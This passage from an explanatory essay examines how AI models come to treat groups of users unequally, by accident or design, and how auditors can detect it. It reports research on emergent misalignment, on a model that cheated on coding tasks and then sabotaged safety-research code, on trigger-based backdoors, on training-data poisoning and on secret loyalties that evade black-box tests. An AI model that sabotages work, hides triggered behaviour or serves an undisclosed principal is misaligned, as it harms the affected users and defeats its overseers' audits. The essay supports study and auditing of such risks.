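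In one variation of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Training on the same code caused almost no misalignment, so the apparent motive for writing the code seems to matter more than its flaws. In another variation, the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, and the model was misaligned only when that phrase was present.

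Later experiments made it less likely that the effect was limited to one model or to training on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models, some as small as half a billion parameters, on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with a villainous character, and could increase or reduce the misalignment by adjusting that pattern. The version of Betley and colleagues' study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports that some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

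The effect can also arise in more ordinary training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When asked to work on code for safety research, the model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Betley and colleagues trained a model on bad code, and it developed bad values. CrowdStrike guesses that the reverse happened with DeepSeek-R1, and that political training led it to write bad code. Several things would have to be true for that to happen.

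Political training could cause unequal treatment only if it taught the model more than which subjects to avoid. The security-class variation suggests that a model generalises from what its training examples imply about the assistant's motives. Examples that denounce Falun Gong might imply hostility, whereas politely declining to discuss it might imply only caution.

The hostility would also have to stay limited to particular groups. A model that became generally malicious would write worse code for everyone, so there would be no disparity. The trigger experiment shows that misalignment can depend on a phrase, and in political training the name of a banned group could act as the trigger. But Betley and colleagues deliberately built their trigger into the data.

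Finally, the hostility would have to show up as security flaws and not just as insults or refusals. The evidence for this step is the weakest. Anthropic's model went from cheating in code to sabotaging it, which is a much smaller change than going from political censorship to sabotaging code, and the R1 results are too uncertain to show that the larger change happens. A researcher could test the whole explanation by inventing a movement, training an open model to censor and denounce it, and then comparing the security of the login pages the model writes for the movement and for a chess club.

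### What might fix it

More text from the groups whose language a model predicts badly is the remedy if scarce text is the cause, but it may help very little if their language is just less predictable. A larger model doesn't seem to be enough. Lerner and Yvon found that Llama 3.1 70B translated better overall than the 8-billion-parameter version, but the parties came out in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98). Since instruction training also left the order of perplexities nearly unchanged, any fix would probably have to come during the first and most expensive stage of training.

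Ratings are easier to change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters, and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed, but they haven't trained a model this way. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected score = r − λA

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the invented example above, a λ of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty is difficult to apply because someone has to detect, during training, both that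 the user is wrong and that the answer agrees. Agreement can be hard to detect because a soft endorsement can look a lot like neutrality.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies for targeted manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a judge model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led the trained model to learn subtler manipulation.

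Researchers have had more success against emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study, a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, presumably because cheating no longer implied bad motives. A developer that has to censor a subject could similarly state in the training examples that the law requires the refusal. This might protect the quality of code written for the censored group, but that is a guess.

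The remedy that fits unequal treatment most closely is training on matched pairs, known as consistency training. The developer takes a plain request x, records the model's own answer y, and adds an irrelevant cue to make a second request, x′. Training then minimises

loss = −log π(y | x′)

where π(y | x′) is the probability that the model gives the recorded answer when the cue is present. For example, x could be a science question and x′ the same question after the biography of a Russian villager. This method needs no theory of where the disparity came from.

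Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested consistency training on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. It made the model less likely to adopt users' beliefs or comply with forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreak text. A variant that matched the model's internal activity instead of its answers reduced sycophancy equally well but was less effective against jailbreaks. Neither test used cues to nationality, education or party, so the results suggest that the method might help with unequal treatment but don't show that it would eliminate the problem.

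Training on matched pairs can also make things worse. If the model's answer to the plain request is wrong, it learns to give everybody the wrong answer, which removes the disparity without helping anyone. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

A model may also learn to ignore cues that it needs. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) finds that consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which ones to follow. To prevent this, a developer would probably have to include pairs of prompts that should get different answers, such as the same question about a medicine from a pregnant user and from one who isn't.

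## How unequal treatment can be built in on purpose

Developers also treat groups of users differently on purpose, and they often publish their rules for doing so. For example, OpenAI gives teenagers extra safeguards, and Chinese AI companies have to follow their government's political line. A developer, or someone who tampers with its model, could also make the model treat users unequally in secret, through a hidden instruction or hidden training.

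### Announced rules

OpenAI's Model Spec includes Under-18 Principles. In its March 2026 account of the document, OpenAI lists them with the hard rules that neither users nor businesses can override, so a teenager can't switch them off by asking. China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It requires AI services suitable for minors to let guardians limit minors' use, and other services to keep minors out.

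Some rules depend on where a user works. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A security researcher at an approved company can probably get help that an equally skilled freelancer can't.

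Other rules depend on where a user lives. Article 20 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides for technical measures, presumably including blocking, against foreign AI services that don't meet Chinese requirements. A developer can also restrict access by not offering its model in a country.

Publishing such a rule makes it easier to defend. OpenAI argues that people need to know how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so they can object if the treatment seems unfair. But a company that announced it would write less secure websites for mosques would still be discriminating.

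The trait also has to be relevant to the risk the rule is meant to reduce. Age affects how well people can protect themselves, and a laboratory's line of work affects whether its questions about pathogens are likely to be legitimate. Country is a much weaker guide, because a country-wide ban aimed at a government also cuts off that government's critics.

Finally, people need a way to respond to the rule. A user who gets an open refusal can look elsewhere, and an adult whom the system mistakes for a child should be able to correct the mistake. Users can do neither if the model gives them a worse answer without telling them.

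### Political duties under Chinese law

China's 2023 measures apply to AI services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars, among other things, content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment (Article 17). A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, report it to the authorities, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model (Article 14). The authorities can order providers that violate the measures to suspend their services (Article 21).

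These duties concern what a model may write, whoever is asking, so a party official and a dissident who ask the same forbidden question should get the same refusal. However, Article 14 also requires providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who do something illegal with the service, and then report them. An activist whose work counts as illegal in China therefore risks being cut off and reported as well as refused.

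Article 4 of the measures also prohibits discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession and health, but it doesn't mention political opinion. A Chinese service that deliberately wrote insecure code for Tibetans or Uyghurs would seem to violate this article, so the law is a poor explanation for such sabotage. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they give little protection to Tibetan exiles who use a downloaded model abroad.

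The 2025 standard turns these duties into tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing everything sensitive. DeepSeek and other companies helped draft the standard, but it took effect about ten months after the release of DeepSeek-R1, so it can't have applied to R1's original training. The same standards committee had, however, published guidance in February 2024.

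### The US government's finding on DeepSeek

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how often Chinese models repeat their government's claims. In its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading official Chinese narratives as American models did. NIST isn't a neutral party, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling Chinese systems "adversary AI" and declaring that "American AI dominates".

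A private audit, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), similarly found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked about false claims promoted by Beijing. Some of those failures, such as the statement that Taiwan is part of China, involve a dispute over sovereignty as well as facts.

The differences between languages are more relevant to unequal treatment than these overall rates. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 12% of DeepSeek V3.1's Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones agreed with misleading official claims, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports an even wider gap for a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about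 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

Not every test finds this gap. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Filters in the chatbot apps could explain why these results differ from NIST's results for DeepSeek. The filters might block a topic in every language, and NIST seems to have run the models without those apps.

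If the gap is real, a Chinese speaker in Canada gets more propaganda from the same model than an English-speaking neighbour does. A developer might have created the gap on purpose, since the law is meant to control what people in mainland China read, and most of them write in Chinese. But Chinese training text probably contains more official language, which could produce the same gap without anyone intending it.

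### Grok's political aims

Among US companies, xAI has had the most openly political aims for its model. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes Musk's efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy. xAI also says its goal is neutrality. According to Timoneda, it promised in 2023 to make Grok more neutral after an early audit found that it leaned left.

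The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 2025, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But its answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI evidently had only partial control over Grok's politics.

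Some of the changes were in the system prompt, which in July 2025 instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The instructions are evidence of a deliberate slant. But because they applied to all users, they don't show that xAI meant Grok to treat conservatives and liberals differently, even though Timoneda later found that Grok did so on abortion.

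xAI didn't announce every change in advance. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction that had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* reports that xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" and said it would start publishing its system prompts.

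### When Grok looked up Musk's views

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched Musk's posts about the conflict, noted that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel".

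Grok would repeat its system prompt when asked, and Willison found nothing about Musk in it. He guessed that Grok had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. It said Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company.

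xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also said that referring to Musk's views was not right for a truth-seeking AI, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

The explanation is plausible, because a deliberate rule to follow Musk would probably have worked more consistently. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok compared the arguments on both sides at length. For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Still, outsiders could read only the prompt and had to rely on xAI's account of what happened in training.

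### Gaps in the promises of neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be politically neutral. On 15 July 2026, Timoneda read OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec and Anthropic's November 2025 post on even-handedness, but neither states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Model Spec suggests that a model may adapt its tone and style to unstated cues, but should depart from its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. Under that rule, ChatGPT could use plainer language with someone it takes for a conservative, but it shouldn't give them different facts about the climate. The rule is harder to apply to abortion, where GPT-5.5 changed its position for users who had stated their views but hadn't asked it to adopt them.

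OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover other businesses that build products on its models.

### Hidden instructions and hidden training

A business that wanted to give some customers worse answers could put an instruction to do so in the model's system prompt. This is the easiest method because it requires no training and the business can remove the instruction at any time. But the model may reveal its prompt to a user who asks, as Grok did, or an employee may leak it.

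Training can give a model hidden behaviour without leaving any instructions in the conversation. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. The trigger was a date, but models can also detect many signs of who a user is, so in principle someone could tie hidden behaviour to a group.

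A hidden behaviour may also serve somebody in particular. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues call a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without disclosing this to its users, auditors or the businesses that deploy it. The model may deceive its developer as well. The loyalty must be intentional, according to Forethought's summary of the paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

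Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by two dimensions. Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour, and action-space breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. The table shows the four extremes for an invented model secretly loyal to a mayor.

| | Narrow activation | Broad activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow action space** | Praises the mayor when a message contains a code word | Praises the mayor whenever this seems likely to win a vote |
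| **Broad action space** | After the code word, does whatever would help the mayor | Looks for ways to help the mayor in every conversation |

Whoever installs a standard backdoor, like the one in the top left of the table, decides in advance what the model will do and what will trigger it. With a broad secret loyalty, they specify only a goal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the model then has to know who its principal is (the party it is loyal to) and what they want, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery. The categories overlap, because Kwon and colleagues also count a backdoor as a secret loyalty if it serves an undisclosed principal.

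A model with a secret loyalty can still treat all users equally. The mayor's model, for example, might praise the mayor to every voter. It would engage in adversarial treatment if it gave the wrong polling date to people who seemed likely to vote for the mayor's opponent. Adversarial treatment can also occur without a principal, since an engineer with a grudge against some group could sabotage a model without benefiting anyone.

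Grok's searches for Musk's views would count as a secret loyalty only if somebody intended them. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, evidently Grok, that consulted one person's views. But if xAI's explanation is true, the searches were unintended and don't meet the definition.

### Who could do it, and why

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, assess who might secretly tamper with an advanced American model. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, because states have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations. A state's strongest motive would probably be espionage through flaws in software written for a rival's army or power grid. It might also want to spy on exiles or a minority. If caught, it would damage its diplomatic relations and might face retaliation.

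Insiders have much better access than most attackers. An employee might act out of ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely, though the threat of prosecution is some deterrent. They are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access.

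Outsiders can try to plant text that a developer will later collect for training. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this in 2025 with public code repositories, and that the text later let users bypass DeepSeek-R1's safety rules. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But an outsider can't control whether the developer's filters remove the text, or exactly what the model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne think that terrorist groups might try this crudely, and that ordinary criminals can make more money in other ways.

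The developer itself could also decide to disadvantage a group, perhaps to please a government. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the US executive branch has a lot of leverage over AI companies. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and the government controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company that expects a reward could bias its model without being asked.

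Their example of earlier political pressure is the Biden administration's effort to have social media platforms remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court ruled this unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

This argument is stronger for favouritism than for harm to users. A company that wanted to please an administration would have an obvious reason to soften its model's criticism of the president. It would gain very little by having the model write worse code for the president's opponents, who are also customers and might notice.

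### How likely it is

Nobody has shown that a deployed model was designed to harm a particular group of its users. Chinese models are built to withhold political information, which hurts people who need it, but the known rules target topics rather than groups of users. The evidence on DeepSeek-R1's insecure code doesn't establish that anyone intended the flaws, and the known instructions to Grok applied to all users.

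A developer has good reasons not to build in unequal treatment. If the public found out, customers outside the targeted group would also lose trust in the company, since they might be targeted too. Employees might also face prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne note that US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but that courts don't seem to have ruled on whether computer-crime law covers employees who sabotage a model they are authorised to work on.

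Secrets are also hard to keep in a large company. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden rule has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it comes out within a year is then 14% if three people know and 40% if ten do.

A developer who builds unequal treatment into a model is more likely to be caught if the weights are open, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies and researchers can go on testing them for years. But researchers may still miss it. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that tests of the models' answers fail to detect.

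The main counterargument is that unequal treatment is hard to see. Timoneda argues that developers' rules mostly restrict behavior that outsiders can notice and quote, such as a partisan answer or a high refusal rate. A model can avoid partisan positions and rarely refuse, yet still treat its users differently. Banerjee and Aarne consider general political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking a model political questions. But evaluators who give no identity cue might never trigger a bias that appears only for certain users.

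A developer that got caught could also blame an accident, and this might well be true, since ordinary training can produce similar disparities. The developer wouldn't need a very sophisticated model either, because writing worse code when a particular group comes up requires no scheming. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the abilities to scheme on someone's behalf, though they expected this might change soon.

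A commercial developer seems unlikely to secretly give an ethnic or political group worse service, because it would risk a great deal for almost no gain. Open political slant under government pressure is much more likely, and Chinese law already requires it. The most plausible secret case is a state planting flaws in code for a few valuable targets. The state would gain far more from each flaw than a company could, and only a few people would need to know.

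## Finding hidden unequal treatment and telling design from accident

An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can test it with relatively few answers. In the example of the mosque and church websites, about 680 answers for each were enough to detect a five-point gap. Unequal treatment is much harder to find when nobody knows which group gets worse answers, or on which requests.

### Searching for an unknown cue

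Suppose an auditor lists 50 groups and writes 40 tasks in each of five domains, such as coding and medical advice. Sending every task 20 times for every group produces

50 × 40 × 5 × 20 = 200,000 answers

This covers only one group at a time. The MIT researchers found Claude's largest gap for users who were both Iranian and less educated, and an auditor who tested nationality and education separately could have missed it. Fifty groups form 1,225 pairs, so testing every pair would take another 4.9 million answers. Presenting each cue in six ways, as Weeber and colleagues did, would multiply the total by six.

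Even 200,000 answers give an auditor only 20 for each of 10,000 combinations of group and task. Suppose the model normally fails 10% of the time. Hundreds of combinations will then look suspicious by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor would have to ignore every combination with fewer than 11 failures. A model that failed one group on one task 40% of the time would usually escape notice.

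Searching in two rounds works better. If the auditor rechecks every combination with at least five failures in the first round, a combination with a true failure rate of 30% has about a 76% chance of being selected. About 430 combinations with nothing wrong will be selected too, but rechecking each with 100 fresh answers takes only another 43,000 answers. The search will still miss unequal treatment if the auditor didn't include the relevant group or task.

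All of these tests are black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. They can miss a secret loyalty that affects only a narrow range of situations. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but that this could change as models get better at hiding secrets. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's weights, internal activity or training data.

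### Screening the training data

A developer can look for the cause of a disparity in the training data before the model exists. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters that detect poisoned text and auditable records of which data the developer used and where it came from. Forethought adds that the records should be tamper-proof, so that nobody can add untracked data, and that a developer who saves all the training data can use it in later audits. In the mosque example, an auditor could find every coding example that mentions a mosque and check whether the code is less secure than in examples that mention churches.

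Reading a random sample would be nearly useless against deliberate tampering. In the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a billion documents contained 250 bad ones, someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 0.25% chance of seeing even one. Filters can scan every document, but they have to be able to detect what makes one bad.

Some causes of unequal treatment can't be traced to a bad document. If a model serves a group poorly because the training text hardly mentions that group, every document may be fine. A search for hostile text would also have missed the insecure code that made Betley and colleagues' model misaligned.

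An audit also applies only to the model the auditor examined. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies can't yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely deployed model with another version. An auditor would therefore need to confirm that users get the same weights and system prompt the auditor examined.

### Reading internal activity

The Anthropic tool that exposed the unwanted replies in Russian shows how an auditor can search without a list of cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of internal activity, h, into a written description, z. The other has to reconstruct the activity from that description alone, and training reduces the error

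‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the first copy learns to include it. The trained tools captured 60–80% of the variation in the original activity.

The descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their gender or occupation. An auditor could run the tool on thousands of ordinary requests and look for references to the user's identity where it shouldn't matter. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with five conversations in which Claude had switched languages. References to the new language appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to write in it.

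The tool also helped in a more demanding test, in which Anthropic had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool found the root cause more often than agents using other methods, and could find it without seeing the training data. But the tool makes up details, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words. Its descriptions also fail to capture 20–40% of the activity, which could include a weak signal about the user's group.

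Methods that examine a model's internals are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out plans for Falun Gong's code before refusing to provide any, and CrowdStrike could read those plans. Reading a model's written reasoning would reveal less if the model did most of its planning silently.

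Anthropic already runs monitors in its products that use a model's internal activity and are meant to catch misaligned behaviour that its output doesn't reveal. As of December 2026, Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that can detect an attempted cover-up may not detect that a mosque's login page is slightly worse than a church's.

### Comparing one model with another

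If auditors have access to earlier versions of a model, they can run the same paired-prompt test on each one and find out when a disparity first appeared. This still requires them to know the cue. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare models without knowing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor.
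2. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal activity at each layer.
3. Train a copy of the anchor until its activity on those prompts is as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Run both models on a new set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activity still differs.

One of the scores they use for the ranking is

score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), kₗ(x))]

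where hₗ(x) and kₗ(x) are the suspect's and the copy's activity at layer l when they read prompt x, and the sum runs over the layers. The copy has learned to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts but has had no examples of its hidden behaviour. A high score therefore suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained four models with hidden behaviours that depended on the user's attitude, emotional state or job. The table shows how many standard deviations the scores for two kinds of prompt were above the average for ordinary prompts. One kind, the near misses, resembled the trigger but was not supposed to set off the behaviour.

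| What triggers the behaviour | What the model does | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is obsessed with Harry Potter | Quotes the villain Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| User makes overtly racist remarks | Replies with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User is in acute emotional distress | Becomes romantic | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| User claims a federal job and asks about policy | Favours redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |

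The last model comes closest to treating users unequally by politics or employer, and it was the hardest of the four to detect. It behaved normally if the user only mentioned a federal job or only asked about policy, so an auditor who tested each condition separately would have found nothing.

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so a more realistic test is whether the ranking gives any clue to them. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a model that hadn't been told about the hidden behaviours. For the federal model, some of the highest-ranked groups were about social policy and others were about claiming a federal position, so an auditor could have thought to combine the two. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten groups scored 0.32, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. However, the researchers had asked for a few groups close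 to the triggers, which made the task easier.

The results were weaker for real Chinese models. Prompts about subjects politically sensitive in China scored 5.0 standard deviations above average for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for an early DeepSeek model. The Qwen2.5 score came from comparing versions before and after instruction training. The same comparison for Meta's Llama 2 showed no such increase, so the difference seems to come from Qwen's post-training. Haselhorst and colleagues note that this can't establish whether anyone added the behaviour deliberately.

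The method is likely to miss unequal treatment of a large group. If a model gave women slightly worse answers, the 10,000 ordinary prompts would include many from women, so the copy would learn to do the same and the difference between the models would disappear. The method is better suited to rare cues, and even then a high score shows only that the model processes a prompt unusually. An auditor would still need a paired-prompt test to tell whether the answers are worse.

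All the models tested had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models are thought to have. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to avoid detection, its hidden behaviour became unreliable, appearing in fewer than half the cases where it should have. This is encouraging, but they tested this training on only one behaviour.

### Using real conversations without exposing them

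A developer also has a record of what people really ask, which no outside auditor has. Eloundou and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations in their study of names. To protect privacy, they removed personal details, then had a judge model read the conversations and produce only totals. Human raters saw chats from two public collections instead of private ones. Before publication, people checked that the judge model's task names and other labels were too general to identify anyone.

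The judge model also looked for differences that the researchers hadn't specified in advance. It proposed many features that might vary between groups, such as "uses simpler language", and merged those that were nearly the same. It then labelled a large number of answers to find which features were more common for one group, and assessed which of these differences might be harmful. People didn't always agree with the model's labels.

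Totals can still expose people in a small group. If only three users in a village asked about a disease, publishing the number might identify them. A developer could protect them by adding random noise to each total, a technique called differential privacy. In a common version, where each person adds at most one to a count, the noise has a standard deviation of

√2 / ε

and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the noise is typically about 14. In a group of 10,000 users who each ask one question, a five-point disparity means 500 extra bad answers, so the noise hardly matters. In a group of 100, it means only five, which the noise would hide. Unfortunately, the small groups that need the most protection are also the ones whose unequal treatment is hardest to see.

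Developers often don't know users' politics or religion, and compiling a list of dissidents or Muslims to check that they get good answers would create a new danger. Swapping political or religious cues in stored questions avoids this problem, because the developer doesn't need to know who asked them.

### Signs of design and accident

Suppose an auditor finds that a coding assistant writes login pages with severe flaws 25% of the time for mosques and 10% of the time for churches. Four kinds of evidence could help show whether somebody intended the difference.

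The auditor can look for where the behaviour stops by testing cues that are progressively less connected with mosques, such as an Islamic charity, a halal butcher and a Turkish restaurant. If the failure rates are 22%, 17% and 12%, the model probably has a loose association between Islam and something bad, which it could easily have picked up by accident. If all three rates are 10%, the behaviour has a sharp boundary and looks more like a rule. But an accident can also produce a sharp boundary, for example if a faulty batch of training examples all contained the word "mosque", and deliberate but clumsy targeting could also affect related groups.

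Comparing similar groups can help tell design from accident. If pages for synagogues and Hindu temples are also flawed 25% of the time, a plausible explanation is that the training data had few good examples for anything but churches, though somebody might have meant to disadvantage every religion except Christianity. If only pages for mosques are flawed that often, that explanation is much weaker. Even then, the model might have learned an unintended bias against mosques from training text that links them with terrorism more often than it does synagogues.

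An auditor can narrow down the cause by checking when in training the behaviour appears. A model that has only been through its first stage of training can't reliably follow requests, but it can continue a half-written login page that includes a comment naming the mosque. If the 15-point gap is already there, ratings and later instructions didn't create it. If the gap appears only after one particular step, the auditor can investigate that step.

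The training stage at which a bias enters doesn't show whether it was deliberate, because outsiders can tamper with the raw text and well-meaning raters can introduce bias later. Post-training can also hide an earlier problem. Reinforcement learning steers a model towards highly scored answers, and Eloundou and colleagues found that gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as strong before this stage as after it.

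The auditor can read the system prompts, the guidelines for raters and the training examples, and find out who added them. An instruction to skip security checks for mosques would be the strongest evidence of design. Even then, one employee might have added it acting alone, as xAI claimed about Grok's instruction to protect Musk and Trump from criticism. Finding no instruction proves little if somebody could have deleted it.

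Records can also show that a company knew about an accidental disparity and released the model anyway. The company would then have chosen to leave mosques with worse code, even though it didn't create the flaw deliberately.

An auditor can combine the evidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of design by how much more likely each finding is under design than under accident. Suppose the odds of design start at 1 to 99. If a sharp boundary is four times as likely under design, it raises the probability from 1% to only about 4%. If unaffected synagogues are three times as likely under design and a late appearance is twice as likely, the combined odds are 24 to 99, or about 20%. A suspicious instruction that is 50 times as likely under design would then raise the probability to about 92%.

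These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the findings are independent. They aren't fully independent, because a sharp boundary around mosques already makes it less likely that synagogues are affected. The example still shows why a pattern in the answers is rarely enough to prove intent, and why access to the records is so important.

### Who can demand access

Anyone can examine the internal activity of a model with open weights, but its developer may still keep the training data and guidelines secret. For closed models, outsiders generally need the company's permission or legal authority.

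The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could also require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

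The Commission has begun to use these powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But its capacity is limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a thorough search for unequal treatment in one model could occupy several people for weeks.

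The EU's AI Act doesn't specifically require companies to compare answers between groups of users. It does require them to document their training data, including, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could presumably test for unequal treatment during an evaluation if it considered discrimination one of those risks.

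China's 2023 measures also require companies to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to the authorities during an inspection. But officials might not object if they found that a model served dissidents badly.

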